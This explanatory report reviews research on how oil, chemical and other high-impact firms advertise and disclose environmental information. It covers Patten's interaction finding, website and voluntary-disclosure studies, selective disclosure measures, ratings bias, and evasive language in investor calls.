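The five companies' spending peaked at $315 million in 2010, which the paper attributes to the climate bills before Congress in 2009 and 2010. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, for which BP was widely blamed, may also explain the peak. According to an article on the website Resilience, BP's promotional spending jumped from $10,000 in 2009 to $168 million in 2010, which would be more than half of the five-company total. In the regression that combines Congress and the media into one index, a spill of that size is associated with roughly $100 million of extra spending, but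 the estimate falls to about $20 million in the model with Congress alone. There was only one such spill in 30 years, and it happened while Congress was debating climate bills, so no statistical method could separate the two effects with much confidence.

Under either interpretation, companies under threat spent more. The study covers only oil companies, so it can't show whether they spend more than firms in cleaner industries. Brulle and colleagues also didn't look at what the ads contained, so some of the money may have paid for ads that never mentioned the environment.

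### Whether oil companies have cut back since 2025

InfluenceMap's figures describe 2021, soon after BP and Shell had pledged to reach net zero. Clean Creatives, which campaigns to stop advertising agencies from working for fossil fuel companies, reviewed 1,859 campaign items from BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell for *Toxic Accounts*, published in March 2026. It concluded that the companies' message shifted from climate leadership in 2021 to energy security in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by 2024 to the idea that the world can't do without oil and gas. The group's head of research told Grist, an environmental news site, that the message stayed much the same in 2025, except that companies also began to present fossil fuels as essential for AI data centres.

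This analysis depends heavily on interpretation. Clean Creatives' research partner analysed the same material with an AI model, and the two lists of key themes had only one in common. One of the few hard numbers is the count of mentions of liquefied natural gas in Shell's yearly report on its energy transition strategy, which rose from 8 in 2021 to 90 in 2024.

The news agency AFP came to nearly the opposite conclusion after analysing over 2,000 American ads that five oil majors had run since 2006. Free Malaysia Today reported in October 2025 that ads focused on fossil fuels had almost disappeared in the 2020s, and that claims of leadership in low-carbon technology had replaced them.

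The two analyses may conflict less than they seem to. AFP also found that companies had recently moved away from carbon neutrality goals and towards technologies such as carbon capture and biofuels. Clean Creatives treats ads for those technologies as a way of selling fossil fuels. Both describe companies retreating from promises to change their business, with much less sign that they are retreating from green claims in general.

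Two more recent cases show that such claims haven't stopped, though they can't establish a trend. In autumn 2025 the ASA was still finding energy ads with a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, in almost the same words as a Shell video from 2021. *Fossil Fuel Companies Rebuked for Greenwashing* (Smetherham, Simelane and Bond, 2026) reports that in September 2026 South Africa's advertising regulator upheld a ruling against TotalEnergies for claiming that a diesel fuel lowers CO₂ emissions. The company's evidence was a 3.6% reduction in tests on one car.

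Oil companies do not seem to be promoting themselves less overall, either. *Advertising Contracts with Big Oil Hit Record High as Profits Soar* (Ormesher, 2026) reports a record number of contracts between agencies and oil companies, though the count does not show what the ads contain. The largest energy companies have also cut their low-carbon spending, according to S&P Global's *Energy majors tout oil growth plans with eye on capital discipline* (2026). The gap between publicity and investment could therefore have grown even if green claims became somewhat rarer.

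Cleaner industries have cut back on green claims more clearly, at least in Europe. Fewer brands of coffee and bottled water call themselves carbon neutral, ahead of an EU ban on such claims from 2026, and H&M and Zalando dropped vague sustainability labels under pressure from regulators. Oil companies may soon face tighter limits too. France plans to restrict fossil fuel advertising from the start of 2027, and *Oil Industry Moves to Weaken Proposed Fossil Fuel Advertising Ban in France* (Marchand and Jordan, 2026) found that TotalEnergies and 14 other companies and trade associations had asked for changes to the draft rules. Until such limits take effect, the difference between oil and cleaner industries may be growing in advertising while it shrinks in company reports.

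## Whether cleaner firms in these industries disclose differently

Oil, chemical and paper companies publish more about the environment on average than other companies, but each industry has both clean and dirty firms. If firms disclose because of their industry's reputation, a chemical company with few toxic releases should still publish a lot. If they disclose because of their own records, these industries might publish more only because they contain more heavy polluters.

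In these industries, a firm's environmental record seems to affect its disclosure, though probably less than it does elsewhere. The claim that high-impact firms disclose heavily whatever their record is therefore about half right. Some researchers find that dirtier firms disclose more and others find that cleaner firms do, partly because they count different kinds of disclosure.

### Patten's study of toxic releases

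Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared what 131 American firms disclosed in their 1990 annual reports with their toxic releases in 1988, the figures for which became public only in 1990. According to the review by Cho and colleagues, firms with higher releases disclosed more, even after Patten controlled for size and industry, as legitimacy theory predicts. But releases made less difference to disclosure in high-impact industries than in others.

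Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing (releases) depends on another (industry). Leaving out company size, one can write it as:

disclosure = a + b × industry + c × releases + d × (industry × releases)

Here "industry" is 1 for a high-impact firm and 0 for any other. An extra unit of releases goes with c more pages in a low-impact industry and c + d more pages in a high-impact one. Patten's result means that c is positive and d is negative. As an invented example, suppose a is 4 pages, b is 6, c is 3 and d is −2, and releases are measured on a scale from 0 to 3.

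| Releases | Pages, low-impact firm | Pages, high-impact firm | Industry gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The high-impact firms in this example disclose heavily whatever their environmental record, since even the cleanest publishes 10 pages. But the industry gap now varies with that record, from six pages among the cleanest firms to zero among the dirtiest.

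This also makes it hard to say how much of the raw difference between industries comes from pollution. Suppose the typical retailer has releases of 0 and publishes 4 pages, while the typical refiner has releases of 3 and publishes 13. If the retailer first moved into refining and then raised its releases to 3, the change of industry would account for six of the nine extra pages and the releases for three. If it raised its releases first, they would account for all nine. Neither order is more correct, so a study that reports one figure for the effect of industry leaves out the important fact that the figure depends on the order.

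Patten's evidence is narrower than the general claim. Mines and power stations did not yet report to the Toxics Release Inventory, so he could not measure their releases. The result also comes from a single year, when the inventory was new and the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 was recent.

### Why a firm's record might matter less

Patten attributed the interaction to how much scrutiny firms already face. A firm in a low-impact industry, such as a furniture maker, faces little political pressure until it turns out to have a poor record. High solvent emissions, for example, might bring it new attention and so a new reason to talk about the environment. Regulators and campaigners already watch chemical companies, so the same emissions would add less to the scrutiny they face.

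A ceiling on disclosure could produce the same pattern. If a checklist has ten topics and a clean oil company already covers nine, a dirty one can score only one point more. The limit might also come from the companies rather than the scoring, since they eventually run out of things worth publishing.

The ceiling explanation requires that clean firms in high-impact industries already disclosed close to the maximum, and they don't seem to have. American industrial firms covered an average of two environmental topics out of seven in 1977 and about five in 2010, so most annual reports in 1990 probably had room for more. The 76 websites that Cho and Roberts scored in 2006 covered an average of 4.14 topics out of 21, and none covered more than ten.

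Clarkson (2012), in a set of lecture slides titled *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure*, reports on a sample of firms from the five most polluting American industries. In 2003, 23% of them published data on their greenhouse gas emissions, and 52% did in 2006, so disclosure was not at a ceiling in 2003. The particular measure that Patten used could still have had one, but the exposure explanation looks more likely.

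The interaction could also be explained by the amount of pollution rather than the industry's reputation. The first hundred tonnes of a pollutant may attract much more attention than a hundred tonnes added to ten thousand. If most high-impact firms are at the upper end of the range, a straight line fitted to them would be flatter than one fitted to other firms, even if a single curve described both groups.

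To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare clean and dirty firms within the same industry, and there are plenty of both. Clarkson's slides include data on 29 American pulp and paper companies, whose toxic releases ranged from 0.019 to 14.21 pounds per $1,000 of sales, a difference of about 750 times.

### Disclosures in money and in words

Dirty firms may also disclose more because the law requires them to. Companies listed in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. As Cho explains, the rules required them to describe the material effects of environmental law on their spending, earnings and competitive position. They also had to report certain environmental lawsuits, including those in which a government sought penalties of more than $100,000. Governments sue heavy polluters more often, so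 these firms have more lawsuits to report even if they don't care about their reputation.

In practice, firms had more choice than the rules imply. The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 1998 that 74% of listed companies broke at least some of the rules. Still, a study that counts lawsuits as disclosure will tend to find that dirtier firms disclose more.

*The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy*, by Cho and Patten, avoids much of this problem by leaving out disclosures about litigation. Lawsuits therefore can't explain why Cho and Patten found more disclosure among worse performers and in high-impact industries. They measured environmental performance with ratings from KLD, which rated firms for investors, and counted monetary disclosures (such as the cost of pollution controls) separately from non-monetary ones. Both kinds varied across the groups of similar-sized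 firms they compared.

Industry seems to matter more for monetary disclosures. Cho and Roberts contrast their website results with Cho and Patten's results from 10-K filings. Among poor performers, monetary disclosure in the filings varied by industry, but the number of environmental topics on websites did not. This may be because the sums a firm reports depend on what it does. A refinery with a poor record has more to report in equipment and clean-up costs than a retailer with a poor record, but the retailer can publish an environmental policy just as easily.

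*Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures* reports that, with size and industry held constant, firms that chose to disclose environmental capital spending had worse environmental performance than those that did not. Their performance also did not improve afterwards relative to the firms that did not disclose. One might have expected cleaner firms to be the ones disclosing this spending, since figures are harder to fake than promises.

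Dirty firms may have more pollution equipment to buy, but the amounts spent were nearly always too small to be financially material. Investors therefore had little need to know them, and firms could choose fairly freely whether to disclose them. Legitimacy theory explains that choice better than voluntary disclosure theory does, at least for the relatively large firms in the sample.

### The websites of the Toxic 100

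Cho and Roberts scored each website's presentation as well as its content, giving one point for each of 20 features, such as a downloadable environmental report, video clips, or an email link to the environmental team. They reasoned that a company with a poor record might try to make a good impression through the design of its site as well as the text. "Toxic 100" in the table refers to the 100 American companies with the worst toxic scores.

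| Average score | Toxic 100 firms | Other firms | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics (of 21), high-impact industries | 5.11 | 3.47 | 1.64 |
| Topics (of 21), other industries | 5.26 | 2.74 | 2.52 |
| Features (of 20), high-impact industries | 6.68 | 3.42 | 3.26 |
| Features (of 20), other industries | 5.84 | 2.37 | 3.47 |

In both kinds of industry, worse polluters covered more topics and had more elaborate websites. After allowing for industry, membership of the Toxic 100 accounted for about 40% of the variation in website presentation scores and 19% of the variation in the number of topics covered. However, some of the presentation features belong to the whole website, so a company that spends heavily on web design for other reasons would also score well.

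The results for topics resemble Patten's interaction. A poor record was associated with 2.52 more topics in other industries but only 1.64 more in high-impact ones, a difference of 0.88. But with 19 firms in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The interaction nearly disappears for presentation. The study is therefore compatible with Patten's result but adds little support for it.

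Cho and Roberts suggest that being on the Toxic 100 is so visible that a listed firm has reason to disclose whatever its industry. This is Patten's explanation in reverse. If a firm needs only one reason to attract scrutiny, a bad record and a distrusted industry each matter less when the firm already has the other. The negative number d in the equation represents both effects. The list was new when Cho and Roberts visited the websites in November 2006, so firms may have been responding to older publicity about their releases.

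Cho and Roberts scored websites with the checklist from *Legitimacy and the Internet* (Patten and Crampton, 2003), which found relatively little negative environmental information on the web pages of 62 American firms. A high score therefore probably reflects favourable or neutral material more than admissions about pollution.

### When cleaner firms disclose more

Clarkson and colleagues found that cleaner firms disclosed more, the opposite of Patten's result. They used 2003 data on 191 American firms in paper, chemicals, oil and gas, metals and mining, and utilities. They scored only voluntary disclosures, made in environmental and social reports and on websites, against a checklist of 95 items. Of these, 79 were "hard" items that outsiders could verify, such as emissions figures, and 16 were "soft" items that they could not.

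The researchers measured performance by the share of toxic waste that firms recycled and by their toxic releases relative to sales. They then ranked firms within each industry. Firms that performed better on either measure also ranked higher for disclosure, but the relationship was fairly weak. A firm ten places higher for recycling ranked about 1.5 places higher for disclosure. The coefficients for recycling were 0.14 for hard disclosure items and 0.11 for soft ones, and those for releases were 0.16 and 0.09.

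These results are compatible with large differences in disclosure between industries, because ranking firms within each industry removes those differences. If every oil company in the sample had published ten times as much, their ranks among oil companies and the coefficients would have been the same.

The study counts against one version of the claim about high-impact firms, that their records make no difference at all, and against the simple form of legitimacy theory, in which the worst performers disclose most. But Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns that voluntary disclosure theory can't explain. Soft items made up 34% of the disclosure scores of the 61 best recyclers and 51% of those of the 61 worst.

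Clean firms can disclose more verifiable data and more general statements, or soft material, than dirty firms and still have a smaller soft share. Suppose a clean paper company scores 30 points, 10 of them soft, and a dirty one scores 14, 7 of them soft. Soft material makes up a third of the clean company's score and half of the dirty one's. The companies differ by 13 points on verifiable data but only 3 on general statements, so a researcher who rewarded verifiable data would see a much bigger difference between them.

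Differences in scoring and sources may partly explain why Clarkson and colleagues disagree with Patten and with Cho and Roberts. Clarkson and colleagues gave firms extra points for comparing their figures with past years or targets, or for breaking them down by plant, while Cho and Roberts's website checklist did not. Patten used annual reports from a time when separate environmental reports were rare.

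Other studies confined to high-impact industries, or nearly so, have had mixed results. Cho and colleagues describe the following ones.

| Firms studied | Published | Disclosure by better performers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 American firms | 1982 | No clear difference |
| 50 firms in steel, oil, paper and electricity | 1990 | No clear difference |
| 191 American firms in five industries | 2008 | More |
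| 324 American electric utilities | 2011 | More |
| 51 Australian mining and manufacturing firms | 2011 | Less |
| 11 Nigerian oil and gas companies | 2014 | More |

On balance, the later studies suggest that cleaner firms disclose more, but they don't settle the question. Eleven companies is a very small sample, and the Australian result is awkward because Clarkson also led that study. Ling followed the analytical framework of Clarkson and colleagues with 74 American firms and found that worse performers disclosed more. Ling measured performance by the share of toxic waste disposed of, which is close to the reverse of the share recycled, so the choice of measure alone seems unlikely to explain the contradiction.

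The relationship between environmental performance and disclosure may not be a straight line. A study of 363 American firms found that both good and poor performers disclosed more than average ones, and a study of 533 Chinese firms found a similar U-shape. If the best, middling and worst firms published 8, 4 and 8 pages, the best-fitting straight line would be flat, and a researcher relying on it would report no relationship. The best firms could be publicising good news while the worst defend themselves, as the two theories predict.

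This might explain some of the null results, and it is one reason not to read too much into the near-zero average that Cho and colleagues calculated from 16 studies. They estimated that about 82% of the variation among the results was not due to sampling error, so the average probably combines real positive and negative relationships.

### Carbon disclosure in China

More recently, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of industry directly in *Carbon Disclosure Effect, Corporate Fundamentals, and Net-zero Emission Target*. They searched the environmental reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for carbon emissions figures, then compared the environmental scores of companies that published such figures with those of companies that did not, for each year from 2018 to 2021.

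Companies that disclosed had better scores overall. The pattern was clear in low-carbon industries, but in high-carbon industries many companies with poor scores disclosed too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that low-carbon firms disclose when they are confident in their record, and that outside pressure makes high-carbon firms disclose even when they lack that confidence.

Cleaner firms disclosed more in the Chinese study, the reverse of Patten's finding. But in both studies, a firm's environmental record predicted its disclosure less well in high-impact industries. A ceiling effect can't easily explain the Chinese result. Only about 3.5% of the observations in the full dataset came from firms that disclosed carbon data, so nearly every firm had room to disclose more.

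Zhou and colleagues did not have carbon emissions data for Chinese companies, so they used a commercial environmental score instead. If that score rewards disclosure, firms that disclose would look cleaner than they are. This problem should affect both kinds of industry, so the contrast between them is more informative than the overall pattern.

The classification of industries is also very broad. About 76% of the observations counted as high-carbon, though the examples given are power, steel, cement and chemicals. With three times as many high-carbon observations as low-carbon ones, we would expect more disclosing poor performers among them even if the underlying rates were equal. China's disclosure rules also mainly target heavily polluting firms, so some of the poor performers may have had little choice. Disclosing because of a rule is still a response to outside pressure, but it is different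 from disclosing to improve a company's public image.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much industry matters with size, state ownership and other characteristics held constant. Their coefficient implies that firms in high-carbon industries had about 2.4 times the odds of disclosing. This fits an industry effect separate from size, but the estimate is hard to interpret because the model supposedly also controls for every fixed characteristic of each firm. Most firms never change industry, and such a model can't normally estimate the effect of industry for those firms.

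### How far the claim holds

Recent evidence suggests that dirtier firms disclose more. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse company reports, describes two studies in which companies with higher total emissions disclosed more about the climate. It also describes a comparison in which companies that had broken environmental rules published longer reports, with more environmental content, than companies with clean records.

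Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, used language models to classify the climate-related paragraphs in reports by 828 companies listed in the United States. Larger and higher-emitting firms made commitments and described specific actions slightly more often than others, but these did not consistently match their numerical targets. The researchers had expected high emitters to be vaguer.

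But total emissions depend on a firm's size and industry as well as its environmental record. An efficient oil company will emit more than a wasteful software company, and a large oil company more than a small one. These findings therefore mostly confirm that big firms in dirty industries disclose a lot. To test whether a firm's record affects its disclosure, researchers have to compare it with competitors of similar size, or measure its releases relative to sales, as Clarkson and colleagues did.

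The most direct test of whether firms in high-impact industries disclose more, whatever their own record, would compare clean firms in those industries with equally clean firms elsewhere. Cho and Roberts come closest. Outside the Toxic 100, high-impact firms covered 0.73 more topics than other firms, a difference that could easily be chance with 38 companies. They also used 1.05 more presentation features, which was closer to statistical significance. The comparison is imperfect because every firm in the sample had some toxic releases, and a firm outside the Toxic 100 could still have a lot of them. A sample that included banks and software companies might show a much wider gap.

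The claim holds reasonably well for the amount that high-impact firms publish. Cleaner firms in these industries don't seem to stop disclosing, and within an industry a firm's environmental record changes how much it discloses only modestly in either direction. The claim fails for the content of the disclosures. Dirtier firms more often mention spending on pollution controls, and soft claims make up about half of their disclosure scores, compared with a third for cleaner firms. An outsider could therefore learn much more from one oil company's report than from another's of the same length.

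## Whether the extra disclosure misleads

Greenwashing means giving a better impression of environmental conduct than the facts support. A retailer can do this with half a page about the trees it planted, while a refiner that publishes 60 pages, including every figure its critics could want, hasn't misled anyone. So Patten's finding that firms with higher toxic releases disclosed more doesn't tell us whether they were honest. Researchers have measured greenwashing in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

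Companies whose business does more environmental damage seem no more likely than others to leave out their worst figures, and perhaps less likely. But when American companies' toxic releases rise relative to sales, their managers talk about the environment slightly more evasively. This evidence doesn't compare one industry with another.

### Leaving out the worst figures

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as disclosing positive information about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding negative information. A company can therefore give a false overall picture even if every figure it publishes is accurate.

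Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied this practice at 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. An earlier manuscript of the paper, by Marquis and Toffel, explains the measure. They bought data from Trucost, a firm that works out which pollutants and natural resources are relevant to each company and puts a cost on the damage from each. They then compared how many of the relevant indicators a company published with how much of its total damage those indicators covered:

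selective disclosure = share of indicators published − share of damage covered

In one of their examples, a company has only two relevant indicators. Its arsenic releases into waterways do $700,000 of damage a year and its greenhouse gases do $300,000.

| Figures published | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greenhouse gases only | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
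| Arsenic only | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A positive score means that a company looks more open than it is to someone who only counts the indicators it publishes. In another example, a railway publishes 22 of its 27 indicators (81%), but they cover only 51% of its environmental damage, so it scores 0.3.

Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively. In the manuscript, companies whose estimated damage was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, or nearly half a standard deviation. The average score was also negative (−0.10), so the typical company wasn't hiding its worst figures by this measure.

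The table shows that a silent company gets the same score as a fully open one. Silence even counts as more selective than average. If less damaging companies are more often silent, this scoring alone could produce the result. But Marquis and Toffel repeated the analysis without the silent companies and got nearly identical results.

Trucost estimated each company's environmental damage by splitting its revenue among 464 industries and multiplying each part by the typical pollution per dollar in that industry. A clean steelmaker and a dirty one with the same sales would therefore get the same estimate. So the finding is about companies in more damaging lines of business, not companies that behave worse than their competitors. That makes it more relevant to differences between industries than it first appears. But the analysis held each company's broad industry constant, so it doesn't directly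 compare oil companies with retailers.

### Whether scrutiny explains the result

In a post for LSE Business Review, the three researchers attribute the result to scrutiny. Environmentally damaging companies may have the most to gain from greenwashing, but they are also more likely to get caught because regulators and campaigners watch them closely.

If that is right, the pattern should be stronger in countries where outsiders can put more pressure on companies, and it was, though not by much. The link between damage and less selective disclosure was about 16% stronger in countries with one standard deviation more environmental groups per person, and about 12% stronger in countries where civil liberties and political rights were one standard deviation better. Marquis and Toffel had predicted that both factors would also affect the average company, but neither made a clear difference, so the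 evidence for scrutiny is weaker than the main finding suggests.

The way the score is calculated could also explain this. Suppose a power company and a food company each have 20 relevant indicators, and each publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions. If greenhouse gases make up 80% of the power company's damage, it scores 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75. If they make up 30% of the food company's damage, it scores 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. The power company looks much less selective, although both disclosed the same indicator.

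Marquis and Toffel note that a steel or cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gases would get a low score, because those gases dominate the environmental damage it does. They partly removed this problem by comparing companies within broad industries, but one of those industries combines electricity, gas and sanitary services, where the mix of pollutants must vary a lot. So part of the result may arise because the figure companies most often publish is the most important one in some heavy industries.

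Even on this reading, the result is evidence against the idea that damaging companies publish many harmless figures to hide the harmful ones. An outsider learns more from the power company's single figure than from the food company's. It remains doubtful whether the power company published its figure because people were watching.

### Ratings that reward disclosure

Ruiz-Blanco, Romero and Fernandez-Feijoo (2021), in *Green, blue or black, but washing*, reached a similar conclusion with a very different measure. They collected 360 reports for 2013 to 2016 from the 100 largest listed companies in the United States. They measured talk by how much of each report dealt with environmental and social topics, giving each sentence one to three points on the scale that Cho and colleagues used, which gives more points for numbers and sums of money. For conduct, they used environmental and social scores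 from Bloomberg, the financial data company. They put both measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured greenwashing as talk minus conduct.

Companies in high-impact industries had lower greenwashing scores. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues also counted a report as greenwashing whenever the company's talk exceeded its conduct. By this measure, they say, companies outside these industries were 2.9 times as likely to greenwash on the environment, and 3.4 times as likely on environmental and social topics combined.

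These ratios come from a logistic regression, so they are almost certainly ratios of odds, which make the difference in rates sound larger than it is. The average and spread of the scores suggest that about seven in ten reports counted as environmental greenwashing. If so, odds 2.9 times as high would mean roughly 78% of reports outside high-impact industries and 55% within them. That is still a large gap, but much smaller than three to one. The cut-off is also arbitrary, because there is no reason to treat 0.5 on the talk scale as equivalent to 0.5 on Bloomberg's.

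A more serious problem is that Bloomberg's scores, like some other commercial ratings, partly measure disclosure. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues themselves report that Bloomberg starts from what the company discloses, checks 120 indicators with the company and public sources, and penalises missing information.

Suppose two companies behave identically and devote the same share of their reports to the environment, so that both score 0.5 for talk. One publishes 90 of the 120 indicators and the other publishes 45. If the conduct score depended only on the number published, the first would get 0.75 and the second about 0.38. Only the second company would count as a greenwasher, purely because it disclosed less. High-impact firms tend to disclose more, so this bias would make them look honest whether or not they are.

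Another result seems to reflect the same bias. Companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines had lower environmental greenwashing scores, a larger difference than the one between industries (0.12 against 0.08). Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues read this as evidence that good guidelines reduce greenwashing. But following the guidelines means publishing more indicators, which would raise a company's Bloomberg score even if its conduct stayed the same.

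The bias probably doesn't account for the whole industry difference. The main regression controlled for whether each company followed the guidelines, whether it issued a separate report and whether an outside firm had checked it, which should remove some of the differences in disclosure. The talk score also has an error in the opposite direction. It gives extra points for numbers, so a company that replaces a vague promise with an exact figure will look more like a greenwasher unless Bloomberg also gives it credit. The industry gap without these problems is hard to estimate, and the study is at best weak support for Marquis and colleagues.

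One of its findings seems to conflict with the scrutiny explanation. Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues expected companies in industries that consumers know well, such as retail, food and banking, to greenwash less because more people are watching them. These companies seemed to greenwash more, although the difference was only marginally significant for environmental greenwashing. Shoppers may know a brand well without knowing how much it pollutes, so being well known may not bring the kind of scrutiny that deters greenwashing.

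### Scores that cannot rank industries

Conduct can also be measured by emissions instead of ratings. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) did this in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* for 200 large European companies, 50 each from energy, materials, industrials and utilities. They measured conduct by carbon emissions relative to revenue, and talk by the grade each company received in 2023 from CDP, which grades companies' answers to a climate questionnaire.

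A letter grade and a quantity of carbon have no common unit, so they standardised both by subtracting the sector average from each company's value and dividing by the sector's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the values are. They reversed the sign for emissions so that a higher number meant better performance. They then subtracted standardised performance from standardised talk to get the greenwashing score.

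Subtracting the sector average from each company's score is a reasonable way to compare a utility with other utilities. But it makes the new average zero in every sector, so it removes any difference between sectors, as Clarkson and colleagues' rankings within industries also do. In the invented example below, talk and performance are scored out of ten.

| Company | Talk | Performance | Talk minus performance | Score after standardising |
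| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil company A | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Oil company B | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Oil company C | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Retailer A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retailer B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Retailer C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All six companies get the same score, even though the three oil companies each exaggerate by five marks and the three retailers don't exaggerate at all. Oil company A, for example, is one standard deviation below its sector's average for both talk and performance, so the two cancel out.

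In the main regression, the other three sectors have scores 0.3 to 0.4 lower than energy, but Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki warn against taking this as evidence that energy companies greenwash the most. The sector averages are equal by construction, so these differences can appear only because the regression also adjusts for things like renewable energy use, which vary by sector.

They also tested how much the choice of rating matters. When they replaced CDP's grades with environmental scores from LSEG, another data provider, the old and new greenwashing scores had a correlation of only 0.54. Membership of a leading national stock index had been one of the strongest predictors of greenwashing, but the association fell from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.02. Companies that used more renewable energy had lower greenwashing scores under both ratings. The test didn't involve Bloomberg's scores, but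 it gives good reason not to rely heavily on any greenwashing result based on a single rating, including Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues' comparison of industries.

### Evasive wording in calls with investors

A company can publish all its figures and still be evasive when discussing them. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) examines what managers said in conference calls, where they present results and take questions from investors. The researchers matched 228,912 transcripts from 2002 to 2019 to financial data. Most of those companies did not report to the Toxics Release Inventory, so the final sample was 5,730 annual observations, each for a company that reported toxic releases and discussed the environment in at least one call that year.

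The researchers looked at the ten words on either side of each environmental term. They counted words that earlier research had linked to deception, such as vague or impersonal expressions, subtracted those linked to truthfulness, and divided the result by the length of the call. The average was slightly below zero, so most managers were not especially evasive by this measure.

Companies used slightly more evasive language after their toxic releases had risen relative to sales. A rise of one standard deviation in releases went with an increase of about 11% of a standard deviation in evasive language. In calls of 8,000 words, that would be roughly one extra evasive word every five calls.

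A word count is a crude way to detect deception, since managers may be vague because they don't know the answer. The paper's title overstates what this method can show. However, the result held when the researchers used a language model to score the passages instead. Companies that used more of this language also paid larger environmental penalties, which suggests that the measure captures something real.

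The best evidence comes from the new chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency added to the register between 2011 and 2019. Companies that had to report them then looked dirtier, even if they were polluting no more than before. Their language became more evasive relative to that of similar, unaffected companies in the same industries. This suggests that managers were reacting to how bad the figures looked.

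None of this shows that high-impact industries are more evasive than others, because the main analysis compares each company with itself over time. An oil company that was equally vague every year would contribute nothing to the result.

The evasive language seems to have misled some investors and rating agencies, at least for a while. Among companies with high releases, those that were more evasive had higher stock returns and a lower estimated cost of equity in the first half of the following year, but these associations weakened or disappeared in the second half. The more evasive companies also received better environmental ratings than their releases would predict. However, more profitable companies also used more evasive language, and the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the companies explains both the language and the returns. The ratings result is another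 reason to doubt ratings as a measure of conduct, since companies may be able to improve their scores through evasive language.

### What would reconcile the findings

Marquis and colleagues found less greenwashing at more damaging companies, while *Strategic Environmental Deception* found more evasive language when companies released more pollution. Both findings could be right if scrutiny deters companies from leaving out figures but not from using evasive language. Campaigners know that a cement works emits carbon dioxide, so they will notice if its owner publishes a water figure but no carbon figure. Proving that a manager was too vague on a call is much harder.

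The timing of the evasive language fits this explanation. Plants must report each year's releases by 1 July of the following year. The link between releases and evasive language was clear in calls during the year of the releases and the first half of the next, but was no longer statistically significant in the second half. Managers may have been vaguer while investors couldn't yet check the releases. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the link could have lost significance without changing much.

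Attention alone doesn't seem to discourage evasive wording. The link between releases and evasive language was stronger at companies where large institutional investors held more of the shares, and the difference was statistically significant. These investors pay closer attention than most, but they also reward companies that sound green. Evasive wording probably depends on whether the people watching can check a claim and would punish a false impression. This could also explain why companies that consumers know well didn't greenwash less in Ruiz-Blanco and colleagues' sample.

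But the two studies differ in so many other ways that their findings may not conflict. One compares published figures from companies in different lines of business across 45 countries, while the other tracks the spoken words of individual American companies over time. A chemical company could publish its most harmful releases every year and still speak more vaguely in the years when they rise.

A better test would follow the same companies over time, recording which figures they leave out and how clearly they write about the environment. If the explanation is right, companies that come under closer scrutiny should start to publish the missing figures, but their language should become no clearer. If their language also became clearer, scrutiny would deter more kinds of misleading disclosure than the evidence so far suggests. If they kept leaving out the same figures, the low scores of damaging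 companies would probably be due more to how common carbon reporting is than to scrutiny.

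## Talking to protect the reputation of the whole industry

Clean firms in high-impact industries, such as chemical companies with few toxic releases, publish a good deal about the environment even though they have less to explain than dirtier competitors. One possible reason is that a clean firm suffers when a dirty one has an accident, so it discloses partly to defend the industry. There is fairly good evidence that chemical firms share a reputation, but much less evidence that they disclose to protect it.

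### How firms come to share a reputation

The basic reasoning comes from *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), an early version of a 1996 article. A group's reputation reflects how its members have behaved on average. Outsiders know only part of any one member's record, so they also judge that member by what they know about the group. Each member therefore gains or loses from what the others did, including those who left long ago.

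The theory requires outsiders to know enough about individual members to give credit to those that behave well, but not so much that they can ignore the group.

Tirole's main example is corruption. After a brief period of corruption, people with bad records have little reputation left to protect, and newcomers are so distrusted that they gain little from honesty, so they become corrupt too. An industry could get stuck in a similar way if the public assumes the worst about every firm and gives none of them credit for spending on safety. This is only an analogy, because Tirole modelled individuals.

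King, Lenox and Barnett applied the idea to industries in a 2002 book chapter. They called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons" because, like a fishery, it benefits everyone but nobody has enough reason to look after it. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes what happens when outsiders can't compare firms. Campaigners may target a company because it is large and visible, even if its competitors are worse. A clean company can publish detailed figures, but they mean little without its competitors' figures, and the detail may make it an easier target. Voluntary disclosure theory assumes nearly the opposite about clean firms.

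Firms can also share a punishment without strictly sharing a reputation. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). The government couldn't tell which firms had contributed to the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. Regulators often set one water pollution standard for a whole industry because that is easier than judging each firm.

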